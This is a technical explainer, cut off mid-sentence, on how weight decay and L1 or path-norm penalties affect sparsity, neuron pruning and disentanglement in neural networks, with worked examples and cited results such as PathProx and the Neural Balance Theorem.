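# How weight decay and related penalties affect sparse and disentangled features in neural networks

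## Weight penalties and the meanings of sparse and disentangled

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. With weight decay, each step also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. Hanson and Pratt described this rule in 1988. It is usually used to keep a network from fitting accidents of its training examples, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that it may be the most widely used technique for this.

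Weight decay may also change how easy a network is to interpret. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents, and experiments on small models suggest that weight decay affects how features are stored. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the model represented nearly all its features under weak decay, far more than it had dimensions, but only about as many features as dimensions under strong decay. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) encoded the words of internet texts in small models and found that features were more often arranged by how they occur together when the models were trained with weight decay. If effects like these carry over to large networks, whoever picks the training settings also affects how interpretable the network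 is, probably without meaning to.

Whether they carry over depends on what one measures. "Sparse", "disentangled" and "interpretable" refer to different properties, and a penalty on weights can increase one without changing the others.

### The update rules

The weights are $w$, the loss is $L(w)$, its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is $\nabla L$, and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is $\eta$. Plain gradient descent repeats the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L(w)$.

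An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The half is a convention that cancels the 2 from differentiation. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda w$, so the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(\nabla L + \lambda w) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L.$$

The right-hand side is weight decay with the factor $1-\eta\lambda$. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove that L2 regularization and weight decay are equivalent for plain gradient descent on batches of data. The matching L2 strength is the decay rate divided by the learning rate, so changing either the L2 strength or the learning rate requires retuning the other.

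The popular optimiser Adam works differently. It keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradients and a running average $\hat v$ of their squares, and divides the first by the root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. An L2 penalty enters the gradient, and Adam rescales it along with everything else. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, keeps the decay outside:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

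Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ come from the loss alone, $\lambda$ is the decay per step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is "decoupled" weight decay, which differs from an L2 penalty under Adam. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that even momentum, which averages gradients over past steps, breaks the equivalence between decoupled decay and an L2 penalty.

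An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$ to the loss. The slope of $|w_i|$ is $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the size of the weight, so each step subtracts a fixed amount:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} - \eta\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

### One weight under each penalty

Ignoring the loss, a weight that starts at 1 and decays by a factor of 0.9 per step goes to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. It is about 0.35 after ten steps and about 0.005 after fifty, and it never reaches zero. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount at each step however small the weight is. If that amount is 0.1, the weight goes to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, and reaches zero at the tenth step. *On the Compression of Neural Networks Using $\ell_0$-Norm Regularization and Weight Pruning* (2021) explains that the L2 pull fades as a weight shrinks, so small weights can take too many passes through the data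 to fall below the threshold for deleting them.

Even the L1 rule needs care in code, because a fixed-size step can jump over zero. If a weight starts at 0.25 and each step subtracts 0.1 times its sign, it goes to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between $-0.05$ and 0.05 forever. Collins and Kohli (2014), in *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks*, note that this version almost never produces exact zeros. They replace it with the shrinkage operator, $w_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\max(|w_i|-\delta,\,0)$, which sets the weight to zero when a step of size $\delta$ would cross zero.

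Now put the loss back. Suppose that the loss on its own would set the weight to $a$, with $L=(w-a)^2$. Adding $\lambda w^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $w = a/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $a$ was zero already. With $\lambda|w|$ instead, a positive solution has to satisfy $w = a-\lambda/2$, and that is possible only when $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. For any $a$ between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$ the best weight is exactly zero. The difference lies in the slope at zero. The squared penalty is flat there, so the slightest push from the loss moves the weight away, whereas the absolute penalty resists any push up to $\lambda$. The survey *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) works this through for five weights with $\lambda=1$, in a linear model whose inputs are mutually orthogonal, so that each weight can settle separately:

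| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Squared penalty | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Absolute penalty | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The squared penalty halves all five weights but sets none to zero. Weight decay has nonetheless been reported to produce sparse networks. The calculation treats each weight alone, whereas weights in a deep network multiply one another, which lets a squared penalty switch off whole neurons. L1 penalties would be the obvious tool for sparsity, but they are less common in deep learning than in simpler models. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) attributes this to L1 penalties working poorly with gradient descent on the irregular loss surfaces of deep networks.

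### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

Three kinds of sparsity come up in this literature. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero. Neuron sparsity means that few neurons in a layer contribute to the function. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input, though different inputs may use different neurons. A layer can have neuron or activation sparsity without having any zero weights. If each input activates ten of a layer's 1,000 neurons, and every neuron is active on some input, the layer has activation sparsity but not neuron sparsity. If 990 of the neurons are dead (never active on the data) and the other ten respond to every input, the layer has neuron sparsity, but the activations of its ten working neurons are dense.

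A matrix has low effective rank when it acts strongly along only a few directions. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Effective rank gives little weight to the small ones. A common formula divides the singular values by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and takes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$. For singular values of 10, 9 and 0.01, the ordinary rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 2.0. A matrix with no zero entries can have low effective rank, and the identity matrix, which is almost all zeros, has the highest rank possible.

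A representation is disentangled if each neuron responds to only one underlying factor of variation in the data, such as the colour or the shape of an object. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons. One, in the image classifier Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

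A toy example shows how much sparsity and disentanglement can differ. The data are four pictures that vary in colour and shape. Layer S has four neurons and layer D has two.

| Picture | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

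Layer S is as sparse as an active layer can be, with one neuron in four active on each picture, but it is entangled because every neuron depends on both colour and shape. In layer D, every neuron is active on every picture, but D1 tracks only colour and D2 only shape, so the layer is disentangled without being sparse. One could still fairly call S1 monosemantic, since "red circle" is a reasonable concept. Whether a layer is disentangled depends on which factors someone listed in advance, and whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what people count as one concept.

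Sparsity does not guarantee disentanglement in trained networks either. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors and found that sparsity constraints did not disentangle the factors. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which exactly one neuron could be active at a time, and some neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider four equally common features, A to D, that each predict a different next word, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The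 argument depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Bricken and colleagues note that under squared error, the two solutions can tie or the monosemantic one can have the lower loss.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions by using feature directions that overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU models to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. But rare features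 are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise, so storing the extra features can be worth the interference. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions, that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy. They also distinguish it from polysemanticity. If layer D is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons become polysemantic because they mix colour with shape, but there is no superposition because the two feature directions remain perpendicular.

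A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo superposition after the first is trained. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as $x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Their training loss was the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths $f_i$. This penalty applies to activations, whereas weight decay applies to weights. Some features stopped activating during training, and the researchers periodically reset them. SAE results may be an unreliable measure of interpretability. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close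 to fully trained ones on several evaluations, and that an SAE can split one feature into several. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models gave as sparse a set of features as SAEs did.

### Scoring disentanglement

When the true factors are known, mutual information gives a way to score a layer. The mutual information $I(n;f)$ between neuron $n$ and factor $f$ is the drop in uncertainty about $f$, in bits, once one knows the neuron's activation. Whittington and colleagues compute it for every pair, then take for each neuron the share that belongs to its best factor:

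$$r_n=\frac{\max_f I(n;f)}{\sum_f I(n;f)}.$$

With $n_f$ factors, a neuron that is equally informative about all of them has $r_n=1/n_f$. The mutual information ratio (MIR) averages $r_n$ over the active neurons and rescales so that this worst case scores 0 and perfect selectivity scores 1:

$$\mathrm{MIR}=\frac{\bar r-1/n_f}{1-1/n_f}.$$

In the table of pictures, S1 and its three neighbours each carry about 0.31 bits of information about colour and the same amount about shape. Every share is therefore one half, so layer S scores 0, while layer D scores 1.

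For a less tidy case, take two neurons and two factors of one bit each:

| | Colour | Shape | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Neuron B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The average share is 0.825, and MIR is $(0.825-0.5)/0.5=0.65$.

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same score, called InfoM (short for InfoModularity). InfoM first divides each mutual information by the factor's entropy, which is its total uncertainty, so that a factor with forty possible values does not outweigh one with four. Both factors here have one bit of entropy, so InfoM is also 0.65.

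*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the older mutual information gap (MIG) factor by factor. For each factor, it takes the two neurons with the highest mutual information with that factor, subtracts the second value from the first and divides by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these gaps. Here the gaps are $0.9-0.2=0.7$ for colour and $0.6-0.1=0.5$ for shape, so MIG is 0.6. If we add a neuron C that copies A exactly, MIR rises to 0.70 because the layer has gained a selective neuron, but MIG drops to 0.25 because the gap for colour falls to zero. Chen and colleagues intended this, since they wanted one neuron per factor. Hsu and colleagues call that property compactness, and they call the property that MIR and InfoM measure modularity. They show that a layer with more active neurons than factors cannot be perfect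 on both.

All these scores depend on estimates of mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes MIG from 10,000 data points by sorting each neuron's values into 20 bins. Hsu and colleagues found that such estimates are very sensitive to the choice of bins.

MIR and InfoM also leave inactive neurons out of the average, which matters because weight penalties can make neurons inactive. Suppose one neuron has a best share of 1.0 and another, which mixes two factors equally, has 0.5. MIR is then 0.5. If a penalty makes the mixed neuron inactive, MIR rises to 1.0, even though the other neuron has not changed and the layer may no longer encode one of the two factors.

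## How weight decay switches off whole neurons

A squared penalty on a single weight shrinks it without making it exactly zero. But a hidden neuron has incoming and outgoing weights, and its effect on the network depends on their product. Because of this, the squared penalty acts as one that can remove the whole neuron.

### From squared weights to a group lasso

Take a ReLU neuron with input weights $w$, bias $b$ (a constant added to its input) and output weights $v$. On an input $x$ it passes $v\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ to the next layer, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Doubling what goes into a ReLU doubles what comes out, and in general $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for any positive $c$. Functions with this property are homogeneous. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ therefore leaves the neuron's contribution as it was:

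$$\frac{v}{c}\,\sigma(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=v\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b).$$

The penalty does change. Write $\|w\|$ for the length of a vector, the root of its summed squares, and leave the bias aside for now. A neuron with $\|w\|=4$ and $\|v\|=1$ costs $\frac12(16+1)=8.5$, times the penalty strength $\lambda$. Halving $w$ and doubling $v$ gives lengths of 2 and 2 and a cost of $\frac12(4+4)=4$, for the same function. No other scaling is cheaper. Half the sum of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers, it equals the product only when the numbers are equal, and here the product is 4 whatever $c$ is. So

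$$\min_{c>0}\ \tfrac12\left(c^2\|w\|^2+\frac{\|v\|^2}{c^2}\right)=\|w\|\,\|v\|.$$

The sum of these products over all neurons is the path norm. Since scale can move freely between the two sets of weights, we can fix every $\|w\|$ at 1 and put all the scale into $v$. The penalty is then $\lambda\sum_k\|v_k\|$, a group lasso in which each group is one neuron's output weights. An unsquared length has a sharp corner at zero, as the absolute value does, so this penalty can set a whole group to zero at once.

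### A neuron below the threshold

In the smallest case, a neuron has one input weight $w$ and one output weight $u$, and only its strength $\theta=uw$ matters. Suppose that the loss alone would set the strength to 0.3 and that $\lambda=0.5$. The quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac12(uw-0.3)^2+\tfrac{0.5}{2}(u^2+w^2).$$

At the best scaling, the penalty equals $0.5\,|\theta|$. For positive $\theta$, the slope of the total is $\theta-0.3+0.5=\theta+0.2$, which is above zero, so the best strength is exactly zero. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty, penalises $\theta$ directly. It minimises $\frac12(\theta-0.3)^2+\frac{0.5}{2}\theta^2$, which gives $\theta=0.3/1.5=0.2$.

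| Strength the loss alone would choose | Ridge regression | Product of two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same reduction for a network made of many such pairs. Training with squared loss and an L2 penalty on both layers amounts to the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

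The squared penalty is still flat at zero, as it was for a single weight, but now the slope of the loss also vanishes there. With respect to $u$, that slope is $(uw-0.3)\,w$, which goes to zero as $w$ shrinks. When both weights are small and equal, the loss raises $u$ at a rate of about $0.3u$ while the penalty lowers it at $0.5u$, so both weights shrink. If the target strength were 1 instead of 0.3, the weights would grow until the strength reached 0.5. With the target at 0.3, the weights shrink by a fixed proportion per step, so gradient descent approaches zero without reaching it.

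### The Neural Balance Theorem

*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) state the general result as the Neural Balance Theorem. If a network minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty, every homogeneous unit has input and output weight vectors of equal length. The proof uses the rescaling argument. If a unit's two lengths differed, rescaling it could lower the penalty without changing the network's function, so the network would not be a minimiser.

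The theorem holds for any architecture. It covers leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero), linear units and, in convolutional networks, whole channels. In a deep network, a weight between two hidden layers is an output weight of one neuron and an input weight of another. Counting half of its square toward each neuron shows that, at the optimum, the sum of all squared weights equals the sum of the products $\|w\|\|v\|$ over the hidden neurons, plus half the sum of the squared weights in the first and last layers. A similar argument for whole matrices with no ReLU between them shows that weight decay favors low rank.

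The idea predates its name and goes back at least to Grandvalet (1998). *Least Absolute Shrinkage is Equivalent to Quadratic Penalization* showed that the lasso gives the same estimate as "adaptive ridge", a squared penalty whose strength adjusts to each weight. Grandvalet and Canu (1998), in *Outcomes of the Equivalence of Adaptive Ridge with Least Absolute Shrinkage*, turned the equivalence into an algorithm and proposed extensions, including one to neural networks. According to Parhi and Nowak, the equivalence was not well known until it was rediscovered in 2015. Around then, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that, for one hidden layer and one output, weight decay amounts to minimising the path norm. In 2019 Savarese and colleagues showed that, when the input is a single number, the path norm is the total amount by which the learned function's slope changes. Parhi and Nowak (2021),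 in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, extended this function-space account to deep ReLU networks.

### How many neurons an optimal network needs

An L1-type penalty usually has solutions with few nonzero terms, and for networks there is an upper bound on how many are needed. Suppose a network has one output and is trained on $N$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. Parhi and Nowak prove that some optimal network has at most $N-(d+1)$ hidden neurons, provided that it also has a skip connection, which adds an unpenalized linear function of the input to the output. If the penalty covers the skip connection too, the bound is $N$.

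Networks with several outputs need a different argument, because each neuron then has a vector of output weights. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, show that with $N$ training examples and $D$ outputs, some optimum has at most $\min(N^2, ND)$ neurons. This improves on an earlier bound of $N(N+1)$ by Jacot and colleagues, but it is still loose. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so the bound allows 500,000 neurons in a layer, far more than practical networks have.

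A second bound from Shenouda and colleagues depends on what the network has learned. Let $r_\Phi$ be the rank of a layer's activations over the training data, and $r_\Psi$ the rank of what the layer passes on. Then an equally good network exists in which that layer has at most $r_\Phi r_\Psi$ neurons, and solving a group lasso with the activations held fixed will find it. They tried this on two convolutional networks that others' recipes had already trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay:

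| Layer | Width before | $r_\Phi r_\Psi$ | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last hidden layer | 512 | about 100 | 99 |
| AlexNet, last hidden layer | 4,096 | about 560 | 555 |
| AlexNet, layer before it | 4,096 | about 3,860 | 2,369 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 9,216 | about 15,500 | 8,208 |

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 93.91% to 93.90% for VGG-19 and from 72.17% to 72.13% for AlexNet with all three layers reduced. The sum of squared weights fell by only 0.2% in VGG-19, from 3,823 to 3,817, but shrinking AlexNet's last hidden layer alone cut it from 1,142 to 961 without raising the training loss. Since the penalty could still fall this much with no increase in loss, AlexNet's training had stopped well short of a minimum of its objective. In both networks, ordinary training with weight decay had left hundreds or thousands of neurons that an optimal solution would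 not need.

All these bounds show that some optimum is narrow, but wider optima can be equally good. A neuron whose lengths multiply to 4 incurs the same penalty as four copies of it, each with a product of 1 and the same input direction. The penalty limits the total strength along each direction, but not the number of neurons that contribute to it.

### Whether the penalty includes the biases

Some implementations of weight decay shrink all parameters, while others exempt the biases. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) proves that this choice matters for networks with a single scalar input, one hidden ReLU layer and an unpenalised skip connection. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. A neuron with input weight $w$, bias $b$ and output weight $v$ adds a kink at $x=-b/w$, where the slope changes by $|v||w|$. If the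 biases are exempt, the path norm is the sum of these changes and doesn't depend on where the kinks are.

Functions with different numbers of kinks can tie for the lowest penalty. For example, the points $(-2,4)$, $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ lie on a parabola. Joining them with straight lines gives three kinks, at $-1$, 0 and 1. The slope rises by 2 at each, for a total penalty of 6. A function with slope $-3$, then 0, then 3 also passes through all five points. It has two kinks, at $-2/3$ and $2/3$, and its slope rises by 3 at each, so its penalty is also 6. The average of the two functions has five kinks and the same penalty. Other data sets allow ties between functions with any number of kinks, even infinitely many.

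When the penalty includes the biases, the length of $(w,b)$ replaces $|w|$, which multiplies the penalty on a kink at $x$ by $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. The two-kink function now has a penalty of $6\sqrt{1+4/9}\approx 7.21$, and the three-kink function has a penalty of $2\sqrt2+2+2\sqrt2\approx 7.66$. Because $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ curves upwards, merging two neighbouring kinks that bend the same way into one kink between them always lowers the total penalty. The merger changes the function only between the two old kinks, so the fit to the data stays the same if no data point lies there.

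Boursier and Flammarion use this to show that the smallest-penalty function that fits the data exactly is always unique. It also has the fewest possible kinks if the data contain no run of six or more points that keeps bending the same way. They give a counterexample with such a run, so including the biases in the penalty does not guarantee the sparsest fit in every case.

They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small data set. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the minimum for those data. Without the biases in the penalty, the kinks were scattered, and one stretch of the function looked almost smooth. This difference depended on the starting weights, and both versions gave sparse functions when the initialisation was small. Sparsity here means few kinks. Many of the 200 neurons can remain nonzero while sharing the same few kinks, so the function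 can be simple even if the layer is not sparse in the strict sense of having few nonzero neurons.

### What gradient descent reaches

The theorems describe minimisers, and training may not find one. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies how two-layer ReLU networks train when they start from large weights. It finds that the network first fits the data quickly, then weight decay shrinks the weights, and finally the neurons condense, meaning that their input weights line up along shared directions. Weight decay favours this alignment, which makes neurons duplicate one another but does not switch them off.

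Weight decay seems to be necessary when training starts from large weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (2026) considers models whose parameters are products of several trained factors. Without decay, gradient descent leaves the weights at their large initial values along some directions, because the loss has no gradient in those directions. Decay shrinks the weights along every direction where the loss does not counteract it.

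Yang and colleagues report that, in practice, gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that the theory allows. Their alternative, PathProx, minimises an equivalent objective. For each neuron, it takes a gradient step and rescales the input weights to length 1. It then applies the shrinkage operator to the output weights as a group, shortening their vector by a fixed amount or setting it to zero if it is already shorter than that.

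They compared the two methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographed house numbers (SVHN). The table gives test accuracy and the share of neurons or channels still active after training.

| Data and network | Active, weight decay | Active, PathProx | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, PathProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST subset, 3 layers of 400 | 100% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
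| MNIST, 6 layers of 400 | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 100% | 48.3% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| SVHN, VGG-19 | 100% | 44.0% | 94.7% | 95.5% |

On the convolutional networks, PathProx removed more than half the units without reducing accuracy, though the share varied a good deal between runs (standard errors of 11 and 14 percentage points). On the MNIST networks, even PathProx removed almost nothing, perhaps partly because the researchers chose the penalty strength for accuracy rather than sparsity.

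Counting exact zeros would favour PathProx by design, since weight decay only approaches zero. To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 800 neurons on MNIST, deleted every neuron whose product $\|w\|\|v\|$ was below 0.00001, and trained the remaining neurons further. Across four penalty strengths and two learning rates, weight decay always left at least 64% of neurons active, or roughly 1,500 of 2,400, while PathProx found smaller networks. The improvement came from PathProx's thresholding step rather than its change of objective, because ordinary gradient descent on the path norm made progress no faster than ordinary weight decay.

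On a small problem, gradient training with weight decay can find a solution with few active neurons. Shenouda and colleagues generated 50 data points from a random network with five neurons, two inputs and three outputs, then trained networks of 150 neurons to fit them. They counted a neuron as active if the absolute values of its output weights summed to more than 0.001. After two million passes over the data with Adam, five neurons were active under weight decay, 85 under an L1 penalty on the individual weights, and 130 with no penalty. Training a large network for that many passes would be impractical.

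### Path norms with a smaller exponent

The path norm stays the same when one neuron is split into several weaker copies, so one remedy is a penalty that increases with such splitting. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) raises each neuron's product of input and output weights to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. For one-dimensional inputs, the penalty is $\sum_k|w_kv_k|^p$. With $p=1$, a neuron of strength $|w_kv_k|=2$ has the same penalty as two neurons of strength 1. With $p=0.4$, the penalty is $2^{0.4}\approx1.32$ for the single neuron and 2 for the pair.

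They prove that with one-dimensional inputs and a free skip connection, every network that fits $N$ points at the lowest such cost has at most $N-2$ active neurons. The bounds for weight decay guarantee only that some optimal network is sparse. The optimal function is also unique for all but finitely many values of $p$, and when $p is below some threshold, it is the sparsest possible fit. For inputs of any dimension, the optimal networks have at most $N$ active neurons, and a small enough $p$ gives the fit with the fewest nonzero input weights and biases. The threshold depends on the data, and nobody has an efficient way to compute it.

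Their main test used six points that rise from 0 to a plateau at 1 and fall back to 0. The sparsest fit needs three neurons. All networks had 80 hidden neurons, the same starting weights and 100,000 passes through the data:

| Training method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | far from the sparsest fit |
| AdamW weight decay | far from the sparsest fit |
| $p=1$, with thresholding | near-sparsest, with one small extra neuron |
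| $p=0.7$, with thresholding | near-sparsest, with one small extra neuron |
| $p=0.4$, with thresholding | the three-neuron fit |

A second test, on ten random 50-dimensional points, gave the same ordering. All the thresholded networks stayed within the theoretical limit of 20 nonzero input weights and biases, and AdamW's network was much denser.

For one-dimensional inputs, the method with $p=1$ is the same as PathProx, so it is designed to find the same solutions as an L2 penalty that exempts the biases. Yet it came close to the sparsest fit, and AdamW did not. Most of the gap between AdamW and the winning method therefore comes from how the training handles small weights, and the exponent accounts for only the last neuron of that gap. AdamW also doesn't exactly apply the penalty in the theorems, because its decay differs from an L2 penalty.

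### GELU and gated units

Many current networks do not use ReLUs. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It turns 1 into about 0.84 and 2 into about 1.95, whereas a homogeneous function would double its output to about 1.68 when the input doubled. GELU therefore lacks the exact rescaling symmetry, so the Neural Balance Theorem and the group-lasso equivalence do not apply to it.

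With GELU, weight decay still tends to switch neurons off, but the effect is weaker. GELU is approximately $z/2$ near zero, so a neuron with small weights again behaves like a product of two factors, its incoming and outgoing weights. The loss gradient on each set of weights shrinks as the other set shrinks, so a strong enough penalty can keep both near zero. The exact formula no longer holds for larger weights.

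Gated units keep the symmetry in one branch. In the SwiGLU layers of Llama-style language models, each hidden neuron computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),$$

and output weights $v$ carry the result onward. SiLU is another smooth function that lacks homogeneity, so rescaling the gate weights $g$ changes the output. The factor $u\cdot x$ is linear, however, and multiplying $u$ by $c$ while dividing $v$ by $c$ changes nothing. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that a SwiGLU layer has as many of these rescalings as a ReLU layer, one per hidden neuron, acting on a different pair of weights. At the optimum an L2 penalty therefore costs $\|u\|\|v\|$ plus $\frac12\|g\|^2$ per neuron. If the first term reaches zero, the gate no longer affects the output and decays as well.

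*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this rescaling, which leaves the network's function unchanged, divides the gradient for $u$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient for $v$ by $c$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore take different training steps, and common safeguards such as a cap on gradient size can affect them differently.

### Fewer neurons can still mix concepts

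When a layer has several outputs, the group lasso favours neurons that feed more than one of them. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, of length 1, and output weights $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Their total penalty is $3+4=7$. A single neuron with the same input weights and output weights $(3,4)$ computes the same function with a penalty of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Shenouda and colleagues prove that such sharing lowers the objective even if the input weights are only nearly the same. In their simulation, the five surviving neurons each fed all three outputs.

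The penalty does not require a shared neuron to detect a single property of the input, though the neuron may do so if that property is useful for several outputs. The penalty depends on the length of $w$, not its direction, so it is the same for a neuron with input weights $(1,0)$, which responds only to the first of two factors, as for one with $(0.71,0.71)$, which responds to both equally. A low neuron count does not help either, because if five neurons are left in a layer that still encodes eight independent factors, at least one must respond to more than one factor.

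## How optimisers and normalisation layers change the effect

In many networks, a normalisation layer rescales a neuron's output to a standard size, so shrinking the neuron's input weights does not weaken it, contrary to the assumption in the group-lasso argument. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks, subtracts the neuron's mean output over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the neuron's input weights double, its raw output and the standard deviation double too, and the normalised output stays the same. Weight decay on these weights therefore does not limit what the network can compute, but it still changes the outcome of training in a way that depends on the optimiser.

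### Why small weights turn faster

Suppose that the loss ignores the length of a weight vector, so that $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives $c\,\nabla L(cw)=\nabla L(w)$, or

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(w).$$

Halving the weights doubles the gradient. A step twice as long, taken from a vector half as long, turns the vector about four times as far. With $\hat w$ for the vector scaled to length 1, a gradient step changes the direction by

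$$\Delta\hat w\approx-\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\nabla L(\hat w).$$

When a normalisation layer follows a weight vector $w$, only the direction of $w$ affects the function. Under SGD with learning rate $\eta$, the effective learning rate is then $\eta/\|w\|^2$, so a vector of length 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 trains like one of length 2 with a learning rate of 0.4. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, which cancels one factor of $\|w\|$ and leaves an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|$. Under both optimisers, weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights short.

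### The balance between decay and gradient steps

The weights do not shrink forever. Moving along $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $w$, and by Pythagoras each gradient step adds $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ to the squared length. If each step also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, as PyTorch's version of AdamW does, decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two effects balance when

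$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2=\eta^2\|g\|^2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The left side of the second equation is roughly the angle through which the vector turns per step. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derive the corresponding values for several optimisers. For AdamW, a vector of $C$ weights settles at

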